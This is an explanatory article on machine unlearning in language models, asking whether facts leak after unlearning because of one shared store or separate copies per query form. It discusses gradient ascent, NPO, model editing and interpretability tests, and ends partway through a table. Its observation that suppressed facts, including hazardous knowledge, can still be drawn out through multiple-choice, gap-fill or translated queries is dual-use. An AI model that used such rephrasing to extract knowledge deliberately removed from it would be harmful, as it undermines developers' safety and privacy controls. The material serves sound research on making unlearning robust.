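# One stored fact or a copy for each way of asking: two explanations of leakage after unlearning

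## A fact forgotten under one query and recalled under another

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses part of what it learned, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions practical reasons for doing this to large language models, such as removing private data and copyrighted books, preventing help with biological weapons, and complying with laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can demand deletion of their data. But a model that seems to have lost a fact often reveals it when someone asks in another way.

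Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use the example of the novelist Stephen King's year of birth, 1947. A developer trains a model on question-and-answer pairs until it stops answering "When was Stephen King born?" The same model may still give 1947 when completing a sentence with the year missing, or pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. This example is an illustration, but they measured the same pattern in two open models. A question, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice item and a translation are different query forms, or ways of asking for a fact. Leakage is recall of a supposedly forgotten fact through a query form that was not used in the unlearning training.

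In Ye and colleagues' second case, suppose the developer trains on running text about King instead, and lowers the probability of the token "1947" wherever King is the topic. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads and writes.) The question and the gap may both fail, because both need that token. But a multiple-choice item needs only the letter A, which the training did not target. Ye and colleagues suspect that such training suppresses surface tokens and leaves the underlying knowledge intact. A correct letter is weaker evidence that the fact survives than a year the model writes without being shown it, because a multiple-choice item prints the right year among its options and a guess will sometimes succeed.

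### Facts, parameters and activations

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Stephen King, year of birth, 1947). The notation separates the fact from its wording. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), for instance, treats "is located in" and "is situated in" as two phrasings of one relation between Paris and France. This notation is convenient for researchers, but a model does not necessarily store exactly one item for each triplet.

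A language model stores whatever facts it holds in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are numbers the model computes anew for each input. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) describes activations as triggers for retrieving what the weights store. The weights store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball whether or not anyone has mentioned him, and the activations produced by his name cause the model to retrieve it.

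The models at issue are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds two updates:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the update from attention, and $m$ is the update from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention consists of several parallel heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies information from them in proportion. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix feeds a large set of units, called neurons, which respond to patterns in the vector. Its second matrix adds something to the vector for each neuron that responds.

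In Beckmann's idealised example, one neuron responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and its outgoing weights add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", so a single weight could carry a fact. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons, so the association is between directions in the vector space and rarely between two identifiable neurons. That makes it harder to tell whether two query forms use the same stored fact or two overlapping ones.

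### What unlearning trains

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the text whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest of the data or, in practice, a sample of what the model should keep. Zhang and colleagues define the ideal result as a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. That model would not have been trained on King's year of birth and could give it only by luck or inference, whatever the query form, so leakage is a clear failure by this standard.

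Retraining costs too much, so most methods adjust the existing model. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after text $x$, and $D_f$ for the forget set. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

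which simply means making the forget-set text as improbable as possible. The quantity has no floor. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon drifts far from its starting point and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization, compares the probability with the one that the original model gave, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

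This loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating the loss gives a step for each example equal to the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start of unlearning, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta$ at 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its old probability gets a multiplier of about 0.18, and the multiplier approaches zero as the answer's probability does. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. Developers commonly add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set.

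Neither formula refers to a specific layer, head or neuron. The symbol $\theta$ covers every parameter, and it enters the loss only through the probability of the forget-set text. Training could lower that probability by cutting the association between King and 1947, or by leaving the association intact and altering some weights in late layers so that the model is less likely to produce the year after this kind of prompt. The gradient gives one direction of change, but that direction depends on how strongly each weight currently affects the probability, which need not match where the model stores the fact. The retain-set term rules out changes that damage other text, but it doesn't specify where in the model changes should occur either. Very different changes inside the model can therefore produce success on the trained query form.

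### The standard picture of recall

We need to know roughly how a model gets from a prompt to a fact to tell which change occurred. The usual account comes largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). It divides recall into stages, which are easiest to follow on a prompt such as "Stephen King's year of birth is".

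First the model builds a representation of the subject. A name often takes several tokens, and "King" on its own could refer to a monarch instead of being part of a name. These models process tokens from left to right, so the last token of the name is the first position with access to all of it, and early attention layers combine information from the name's tokens there.

The next stage is lookup, in which the early and middle layers add stored attributes to the model's representation of the subject. King's vector would acquire novels, horror and Maine as well as 1947, whatever question follows. Geva and colleagues studied this stage in GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each. They translated the vector at the last subject token into its 50 nearest vocabulary items and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs on the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly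 half. Setting the MLP updates at that position to zero over ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Meng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. They then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state at the last subject token, in layer 15 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention's recovered 1.6. These findings led to the common view that facts about a subject are stored in MLP weights and retrieved as the model processes the subject's name.

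The relation, "year of birth", has to reach the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the relation words had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did.

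The remaining stage is the readout, the later computation that selects the requested attribute and turns it into an answer. In the subject's vector, the requested attribute ranked on average only around 1,000th among vocabulary items, and attention heads at the last position lifted it to the top. In GPT-2, this extraction happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. However, in 30.2 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2, some head had the link between subject and attribute in its own weights, so the readout may hold part of the stored information about a subject as well as reading it.

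*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation words and promote attributes of the right kind almost regardless of the subject, at least in smaller models. A prompt that asks for a city would thus make city names in general more likely before any information specific to the subject arrives. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLP layers in the GPT and LLaMA families, but found that early attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen. Corrupting the attention updates in those layers of the Qwen models made little difference, and only a harsher intervention, which zeroed the updates over five layers at a time, supported this finding. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman,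 Shapira and Goldberg (2026) find that the lookup is spread over several layers, which need not be adjacent.

A simpler limit matters most for leakage. Geva and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues before them, used only one query form, statements for the model to complete. A multiple-choice item puts the answer in the prompt and asks for a letter, and a question in French may use different tokens for everything except the name. The standard picture leaves open whether these forms pass through the same lookup stage, and later sections test this.

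### Ablation, activation patching and probing

Most of those tests use one of three techniques, two of which have already appeared above without their names.

Ablation means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what fails. When Geva and colleagues ablated the early MLP updates, most of the subject's attributes disappeared. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ablation removes everything a component contributes, including its part in representing the prompt's language or grammar. An answer can therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to the fact.

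Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of saving an MLP output while the model reads "The Louvre is in", pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that output carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Pairing the English prompt about the Colosseum with its Italian translation would instead detect states that carry information about the language, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would detect those that carry information about the relation.

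Both techniques can mislead when a model has redundant components. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, ablating just one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test of one component at a time would find no store at all. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have seen this in practice, in attention heads that take over part of the work when an experimenter disables the usual ones. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence about how many copies of a fact the model stores.

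Probing means training a small classifier to read some property from a model's activations. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer and treated the layers where accuracy rose steeply as the lookup stage. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. If a probe could still read 1947 from the activations after unlearning, some trace of the fact would have survived, but the probe alone could not show that the model uses that trace to fill the gap in the sentence.

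After the training, the model no longer answers the question about King but still fills the gap. A route is the internal computation that leads from a query form to the answer. Both routes may lead to a single stored association between King and 1947, in which case the training damaged the route from the question and left the association intact. Or the model may have stored the year more than once, in which case the training destroyed the copy it used to answer the question but not the one it uses to fill the gap. The two answers alone are equally consistent with both explanations.

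## What the two accounts claim and predict

Both explanations of the leak about King's year of birth concern what different query forms share inside the model. Written as simple mathematical models, the explanations differ in fewer predictions than one might expect. Let $f$ be a fact and $r$ a query form ($r$ no longer stands for the relation in a triplet).

### One store with many readouts

The shared-representation account holds that the routes to a fact converge on one stored representation of it, $z_f$:

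$$\text{answer}_r(f) = g_r(z_f)$$

Here $g_r$, the readout for form $r$, turns the stored fact into a year, an option letter or a French word. The readout depends only on the form, so the same computation would produce an option letter for King's year of birth and for the capital of Peru. Without this condition the account would rule nothing out, because a readout that differed from fact to fact could store the facts itself.

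Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compare this picture with a well-designed database, where different queries for a fact draw on a single source and so return consistent results. They go on to argue against it, but the picture has had real successes, mainly in localized editing, which changes a fact by altering the weights where researchers think the model stores it. Meng and colleagues proposed that an MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector identifying the subject and puts out properties of that subject. They treated the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$, and rewrote one entry:

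$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The value $v_*$ is a vector optimised so that the model gives a new answer. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and what $W$ returned for $k_*$ before the update. After the update, the matrix returns $v_*$ for this subject, while its outputs for other keys change as little as possible. The key contains no information about how a question is asked, so if the model looks the subject up in this matrix for every form of question, one edit should change the answer to all of them.

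In 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false answer, the new answer became more probable than the old one on 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. This is good evidence that changing a single layer can control a fact across wordings. But the reworded prompts were still text for the model to complete, and a newly written association could outweigh older copies elsewhere without removing them. Meng and colleagues also note that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, and altering both takes two edits. So even under the one-stored-fact account, "When was Stephen King born?" and "Which horror novelist was born in 1947?" may draw on different stored items, and a leak through the reversed question would not refute that account.

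### A store for each form

The route-specific-copies account holds that different routes read the same fact from different parameters:

$$\text{answer}_r(f) = g_r(z_{f,r})$$

The question and the gap in the sentence would each have their own record of 1947, in weights that serve that form.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, defend a version of this. They reject the assumption that a fact always corresponds to a small, fixed set of MLP neurons. For many facts, they argue, the relevant neurons depend on the query, and attention selects them for each query. Other facts depend on much the same neurons however the query is worded, and Chen and colleagues regard the older assumption as a simplified version of their own. Elhelo and colleagues make a similar claim about larger differences in the form of the query. Answering an open question and judging whether a statement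 is true are different operations on a fact, and they infer from ablations that a model uses different parameters for each. They conclude cautiously that storage is organised "at least in part" by the form of the query.

These two versions divide query forms differently. Chen and colleagues compare rewordings of one statement, whereas Elhelo and colleagues average over rewordings and compare operations. If a developer unlearned only one wording, Chen and colleagues' version would predict leaks through other wordings of the same statement, but Elhelo and colleagues' version need not. A copies account that doesn't specify what counts as a separate form is hard to test, because its defender can attribute any leak to another form with its own copy.

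There are general reasons to favor each account. Separate copies use up capacity, as Elhelo and colleagues point out. It is also unclear how a model would learn them. King's year of birth probably appeared many times in the running text a model was trained on and rarely or never in a multiple-choice item, yet the model can answer the item. If it does so from a separate copy, training on prose must somehow have created that copy. On the other hand, next-token training rewards correct predictions in each context, whether or not the model keeps a fact in one place. Overlapping associations that developed in different contexts would work as well as a single store.

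### Mixed stores, access failure and interchangeable redundancy

The mixed account gives a fact a shared part and further parts that serve only some routes:

$$\text{answer}_r(f) = g_r(z_f,\, u_{f,r})$$

Damage to $z_f$ weakens recall under every form, while damage to $u_{f,r}$ weakens it under only one. The shared-representation account is the case where $u$ is empty, and the route-specific-copies account is the case where $z$ is empty, so the two accounts disagree about how much of the fact is stored in each part. The readout heads where Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and attributes are natural candidates for $u$.

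Access failure is a different idea. The model stores the fact once, but a given query form does not bring the model into a state that retrieves it:

$$\text{answer}_r(f) = g(z_f,\, c_r)$$

Here $c_r$ is the internal state that the form produces just before the answer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a model that completed "The capital of X is" but failed on "- Capital of X:", and they could restore the answer by replacing only that state. Such a model may never have learned to retrieve new facts through the failing form, so no part of it needs to be damaged. Unlearning could train a model into the same condition, for instance by teaching it to enter a refusing state whenever someone asks a direct question about King. Other forms would not trigger that state, so the model would still give the year.

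*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms that suit this case. A model *encodes* a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time on at least one prompt that recreates the text where the fact originally appeared. It *knows* the fact if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject. After leaky unlearning, a model may still encode the fact but no longer know it. The definitions concern only behaviour, though, so a model would count as encoding the fact whether it kept one surviving copy or an intact shared fact.

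Calderon and colleagues also report that models are worse at generating answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but no worse at picking them out in a multiple-choice test. They read this as a failure of recall, not storage. But a multiple-choice version of "Which horror novelist was born in 1947?" lists King among the options, so a model could answer by recalling each candidate's year of birth from the name. Success would then confirm the undisputed association from King to 1947, but leave open whether the model has a usable association from 1947 to King.

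Interchangeable redundancy means that several stores or paths can serve the same query, whereas a copy tied to query forms serves some forms and not others. Elhelo and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest testing for redundancy by finding a set of components that supports a fact under one form, excluding it, and searching again under the same form. Redundancy makes a fact hard to remove, but it does not explain leakage by itself. If any of three stores can supply the answer to the open question, unlearning can make that question fail either by disabling all three or by altering something further along the route. Disabling all three removes the fact from the other forms too, so only the second change leaves a leak, and it would also do so with a single store.

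### Measuring carry-over

Carry-over of forgetting compares the loss on an untrained form with the loss on the trained one. Let $A_r$ be accuracy under form $r$ before unlearning, $A'_r$ accuracy afterwards, and $p_r$ the accuracy of pure guessing. For training on form $a$ and testing on form $b$,

$$d_r = \frac{A_r - A'_r}{A_r - p_r}, \qquad \text{carry-over}_{a\to b} = \frac{d_b}{d_a}$$

A $d_r$ of 0 means the form lost nothing, and a $d_r$ of 1 means its accuracy fell to guessing level. A carry-over of 1 means both forms lost the same proportion of what they had.

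Suppose unlearning on open questions lowers accuracy on them from 0.90 to 0.05, where guessing is worth nothing. Accuracy on four-option questions about the same facts falls from 0.80 to 0.70, where guessing is worth 0.25. Then

$$d_a = \frac{0.90-0.05}{0.90} \approx 0.94, \qquad d_b = \frac{0.80-0.70}{0.80-0.25} \approx 0.18, \qquad \frac{d_b}{d_a} \approx 0.19$$

About a fifth of the forgetting carried over. Without the correction for chance, $d_b$ would be 0.125 and carry-over about 0.13. The correction matters more when forgetting is thorough. If multiple-choice accuracy had dropped to 0.25, the level expected from guessing, the uncorrected carry-over would be 0.73, wrongly suggesting that the model had kept a good part of the knowledge. The corrected figure would be 1.06, slightly above 1 because the model kept a little accuracy on the open questions.

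The ratio becomes unstable when $d_a$ is small or when accuracy under form $b$ was close to chance at the start. A value of $d_b$ clearly above 1 also needs careful interpretation, because it means the model picks the right option less often than chance. The model may be identifying the right option and avoiding it, which requires the fact. Carry-over from $a$ to $b$ may also differ from carry-over from $b$ to $a$. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports such an asymmetry where the forms are languages.

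### Three histories behind one number

The carry-over of 0.19 in the example fits at least three accounts of what training did to the model.

Training may have destroyed the copy used for open questions and left the multiple-choice copy untouched. The fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would then be a side effect of changing the weights.

Or the shared fact may be intact, and training may have changed only the readout for open questions. The model uses that readout for every fact, so a crude change would ruin its answers to open questions in general. The retain-set term penalises such damage, but training could avoid the penalty by adding a narrow exception to the readout for open questions about King.

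It is also possible that training weakened the one shared fact and that what remains is enough for recognition. A small calculation shows how far this can go. Say the stored fact gives the right answer a weight $w$, each rival answer has a weight of 1, and the model chooses in proportion to weight. Against $n$ rivals, the right answer then has probability

$$\frac{w}{w+n}$$

Suppose an open question has 360 plausible rivals. The model answers correctly with probability 0.90 when $w = 3{,}240$ and 0.05 when $w = 19$. A four-option question has only three rivals, so the same drop in $w$ lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.999 to 0.86. If the model also mishandles the multiple-choice format on 27 per cent of items and guesses on those, its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70, as in the example. Training has removed more than 99 per cent of a single stored quantity, yet the multiple-choice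 result looks as if it came from a separate copy that training barely changed.

A leak alone therefore cannot show which account is correct. The difference matters in practice because more training of the same kind might remove a weakened fact but would not affect an intact copy that serves another form, so a developer facing copies would have to train on more forms. A simple extra test, with twenty answer options instead of four, would partly help to distinguish the accounts. With 19 wrong options, the calculated probability of success falls to 0.50 for the weakened fact but stays at 0.99 for an intact one. A steep decline would therefore suggest a weak trace, while little or no decline would show that something strong survives, though not whether it is a second copy or a shared fact behind an altered readout.

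### When forgetting carries over completely

High carry-over is ambiguous too, although low carry-over gets more attention. It could mean that training reached one shared fact, or that it damaged everything the model associates with the subject. Ye and colleagues propose an unlearning method that does such damage on purpose, by redirecting the model's internal concept of the target person to someone else. In their example, Stephen King becomes Donald Trump. A model changed in this way will get King's year of birth wrong however the question is asked, whether it stores one copy of the year or ten.

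Suppressing the answer word has a similar effect, since it makes the question and the gap fail together. A test that used only those two forms would give a carry-over near 1, even though the association between King and the year might be intact.

Two controls test for these possibilities. The tester can ask about other facts about the subject, such as King's birthplace, to see whether the damage extends to King in general. The tester can also ask about other facts with the same answer, such as David Bowie's birth year, which is also 1947, to see whether the model has lost the word. High carry-over points to a change in this fact only if the model stays accurate on both controls.

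In model editing, the same-answer control has already shown that one apparent success was misleading. Meng and colleagues compared their own method with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL. After fine-tuning, the new, false answer was more probable than the old one on 87.9 per cent of reworded prompts, which suggests that the stored fact had changed. But much of this apparent generalisation came from the model favouring the new answer even for subjects nobody had edited. On prompts about other subjects for which the old answer was correct, that answer was the more probable of the two in 78.1 per cent of cases before the edit and 40.4 per cent afterwards. With their own method, the figure after the edit was 75.4 per cent.

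Unrelated facts tested under the same query form provide a useful third comparison, since training can impair a whole form. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearning also damaged claims in the retain sets, most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple-choice questions. Forgetting of the claims marked for removal was instead strongest on true-or-false questions and on questions about whether a reason explains an assertion, and weaker on fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. A tester who looked only at the removed claims could not tell how much of the loss under each form came from general damage to that form, but the losses on retained claims give an estimate.

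### Tests that could separate the accounts

The two accounts differ most sharply in their predictions about ablation. On the shared-representation account, switching off part of $z_f$ harms the fact under every form, and switching off part of $g_r$ harms every fact under one form. No component should affect only King's year of birth and only in open questions. If removing some components does harm that fact in open questions, but spares it in other forms and spares other facts in open questions, the simple version of the account is wrong. Elhelo and colleagues report finding such components. The mixed account also predicts them, so the remaining question is how much of the fact the form-specific parts contain.

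Another test is to erase the fact at the lookup stage. Guo and colleagues argue that altering only the readout leaves the fact among the model's activations, where another way of asking could still extract it. They conclude that a change at the lookup stage should work across all forms of the question. This follows if all forms share one lookup. If different forms use different copies, erasing one copy should leave the forms that use the others working. The test can distinguish the two accounts only if the erasure is narrow. Training that alters whole MLP layers could destroy several copies in the same layers, and complete forgetting would then fit both accounts.

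Swapping internal states between runs tests for access failure, but the result depends on where the replacement state comes from. A state from a successful run on the same fact may contain the answer, so recovering the answer this way is weak evidence that the model still stores it. If a state from a run about a different fact restores the answer, the model must still store that answer somewhere the failing form can reach, because the replacement state could not have supplied it. This rules out deletion but does not quite establish a single store. On Chen and colleagues' view, the context helps to select which neurons respond, so the new state might direct the model to another form's copy.

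The order in which a model acquires a fact under different forms provides a test without any intervention. Let $E(f,r)$ be the first training checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieves $f$ under form $r$, and $E(f,\bar{r})$ the first at which it does so under any other form. Let $E(\cdot,r)$ be the first checkpoint at which it can handle form $r$ at all, which Elhelo and colleagues set at reliable retrieval of a quarter of the facts. With one shared store, they reason,

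$$E(f,r) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{r}),\; E(\cdot,r)\big)$$

If every form of question draws on the same stored fact, the fact should be available through a form once the model has stored the fact and can handle that form. This prediction failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 combinations of fact and form in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a model with public training checkpoints.

Elhelo and colleagues treat the violations as direct evidence against a shared store, but a weak shared fact would also produce some of them, because the model would be able to recognise the fact before it could generate it. Their results partly fit this. Excluding true-or-false judgements, facts that had emerged under a recognition form appeared on time in another form in 3 to 42 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 90 per cent for facts that had emerged under a generation form. Weakness does not explain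 the delays as well for facts the model could already generate. Access failure could still explain those delays, since a model that retrieves a quarter of the facts through a form may not yet be able to retrieve the rest.

They also ran a statistical version of the test. They argue that if a fact's availability does not depend on the form of the question, the log-probability of the right answer should be the sum of one term for the fact and one for the form. They rejected this additive model at every checkpoint, and in the final model the interaction between fact and form explained 23 per cent of the variance. But a single store can also produce a large interaction. In the calculation above, one stored quantity $w$ determines both probabilities, and weakening it lowers the log-probability by 2.9 for the open question but by only 0.15 for the four-option question.

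The table lists what each account predicts, assuming the controls have ruled out damage to the subject, the answer word and the form as a whole. Cells in bold distinguish the two main accounts from each other or from an intermediate possibility. The rows for carry-over and order of acquisition have no bold cells, because access failure or a weakened fact can produce the same results as separate copies.

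| Observation | Shared representation | Route-specific copies | Mixed | Access failure | Interchangeable redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over from one trained form | High if training weakened the fact, low if it changed a readout | Low, unless training reached several copies | Intermediate | Low if training changed only access | High, unless training changed only a readout |
| Separate ablation of one fact under one form | **Impossible** | **Possible for each form** | **Possible in part; other components serve all forms** | Impossible | **Removing one store affects no form** |
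| Narrow erasure at the lookup stage | **Every form fails** | **Other forms survive** | Every form weakens, to different degrees | Every form fails | No form fails until all stores are gone |
| Swapping in a state from a run on another fact | No effect if the fact is gone | No effect, unless the state selects another copy | Partial recovery at most | **Recall returns** | No effect if all stores are gone |
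| Order of acquisition | Together, once the model can handle each form | Separately | Partly together | Separately | Together |

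## Measuring whether forgetting carries over between query forms

The carry-over ratio compares one trained form with one tested form, so a full experiment measures it for every pair. For each trained form, the tester starts from the same original model, trains it to forget the same facts through that form, and then asks for them through all the forms. The chance-corrected ratios fill a matrix with a row for each trained form and a column for each tested form. The diagonal, where the two forms match, is always 1. A second matrix records how much the model forgot of the facts it should have kept, including others about the same subject or with the same answer.

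All the runs should reach about the same depth of forgetting, because carry-over changes with depth even when the model stores the fact only once. In the earlier calculation, where $w$ was the strength of that single stored fact, carry-over was 0.19 once accuracy on the open question had fallen to 0.05. If training stops when that accuracy has halved, $w$ falls from 3,240 to about 295, multiple-choice accuracy barely changes, and carry-over is 0.02.

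### What the shape of the matrix suggests

A uniform matrix is as ambiguous as a single ratio. Values near 1 everywhere could mean that unlearning weakened a shared fact, damaged everything about the subject, or trained the model to refuse whenever the subject comes up. Low values everywhere off the diagonal could mean either separate copies or altered readouts.

The matrix may instead fall into blocks, where forgetting carries over strongly between forms in the same block but weakly between blocks. Questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts might form one block, and multiple-choice and true-or-false items another. Under the route-specific-copies account, each block has its own copy of the fact. Under the shared-representation account, the forms in a block share a later step, such as producing the same answer word.

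An asymmetric matrix can be more informative. Suppose training on four-option questions weakens a single stored fact until accuracy on them is 0.30, just above guessing. In the same calculation, $w$ is then about 1.3, accuracy on the open question is below 0.01, and carry-over is slightly above 1. So if a shared fact is weakened, carry-over should be nearly complete from recognition to recall but only 0.19 in the other direction, because recognition needs less information. With separate copies, carry-over should be low in both directions. The most useful cell is therefore the one for training on multiple choice and testing with open questions. A low value there would count against a weakened shared fact, although it could also mean that training changed only how the model picks letters.

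### Open questions, gaps and option letters

Ye and colleagues filled in part of such a matrix for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their targets were 200 well-known people from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning what models learned about real people in their original training. They first compared open, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, then added a fourth form, an open question that the model must answer letter by letter.

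The study tested four unlearning methods. Rejection tuning trains the model on questions paired with refusals such as "I don't know". Direct preference optimization (DPO) also rewards refusals, and it lowers the probability of the original answer. Both train on question-and-answer pairs. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) train on running text about the person. No run trained on multiple-choice items, so the most useful condition is missing.

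The measure was the probability the model gave to the whole correct answer, which can fall before the model gets anything wrong. After rejection tuning, Llama's probability fell by 58 per cent on open questions, 34 per cent on gap-fill questions and under 6 per cent on multiple choice. These figures are not corrected for chance. The table below corrects the multiple-choice figures, assuming four options, and sets each loss beside the loss on facts the model should have kept.

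| Model and method | Open question | Gap | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 31 / 14 | 15 / 4 |
| Llama, NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 30 / 12 | 17 / 5 |
| Llama, rejection tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 9 / 9 | 19 / 14 |
| Llama, DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 7 / 2 | 12 / 6 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42 / 16 | 41 / 16 | 5 / 2 | 55 / 42 |
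| Mistral, NPO | 53 / 27 | 55 / 32 | 6 / 1 | 80 / 72 |
| Mistral, rejection tuning | 33 / 13 | 24 / 35 | 18 / 22 | −3 / −7 |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 / 16 | 38 / 29 | 17 / 20 | 51 / 45 |

*Percentage of the correct answer's probability lost, on target facts / on retained facts.*

Rejection tuning on Llama has a carry-over of only 0.15 from open questions to multiple choice, but this is not good evidence for separate copies. The model also lost 48 per cent on open questions about facts it should have kept, nearly as much as on the targets. It had mostly learned to refuse open questions, and Ye and colleagues saw it refuse questions unrelated to the targets. There is no reason to expect a tendency to refuse open questions to affect the model's choice of option letters, however it stores the facts.

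On Llama, the methods that train on text lowered multiple-choice accuracy more than the two refusal methods did, but on Mistral they lowered it less. The retained facts also explain this reversal. Under the refusal methods, Mistral's multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly more on retained facts than on targets, so the drop doesn't show that the model forgot the targets in particular.

Gradient ascent and NPO on Llama give better evidence, because the targets lost clearly more than the retained facts under all four forms. Even here, only two comparisons isolate the effect of the form. These are between gaps and multiple choice, and between open questions and spelled-out answers, because each pair asks for the same knowledge. The open questions and the gaps may ask about different facts. From gaps to multiple choice, carry-over under gradient ascent was 0.63 on Llama and 0.12 on Mistral.

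A single stored copy of each fact could explain both results. On Llama, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.77 to 0.40 for fill-in-the-gap questions and from 0.71 to 0.57 for multiple choice. Suppose a single quantity $w$ serves both forms, each gap has 12 plausible rival answers, and the model mishandles the multiple-choice format on 32 per cent of items and guesses on those. A fall in $w$ from 41 to 7.8 then reproduces all four averages. Because this model has four adjustable numbers and only four averages to match, the fit is not evidence for a single store, but it shows that averages like these cannot rule one out. Results for individual facts would be harder to account for in this way.

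The copies account does not easily explain the results for spelled-out answers. Under gradient ascent, Llama lost 42 per cent on open questions but 15 per cent when it had to spell the answers to the same questions. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish copies by the operation the model performs on a fact. Answering an open question requires the same operation, recall, whether the model writes the answer as a word or letter by letter, so both forms should use the same copy. The difference is easier to explain as an effect on the readout, if training made certain tokens less likely and left the fact in place, as Ye and colleagues suspect. Mistral lost far more on spelled-out answers, but it lost nearly as much on the retained facts, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

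### New questions in the same forms

A separate copy for each form cannot explain a leak between two questions of the same form. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* provides such a case. The study extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote up to eight questions about each, two in each of four forms: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. It then split the questions into two sets, with each form having as many questions in one set as in the other. Training on one set and testing on the other changes the particular question but not the mix of forms.

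In one run on computer science papers, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was trained on the first set with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained questions. Exact-match accuracy fell from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent on the trained questions, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 per cent on the other questions about the same claims, a carry-over of about 0.03.

| Form | Trained questions | Other questions on the same claims | Retained claims from cited papers |
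|---|---|---|---|
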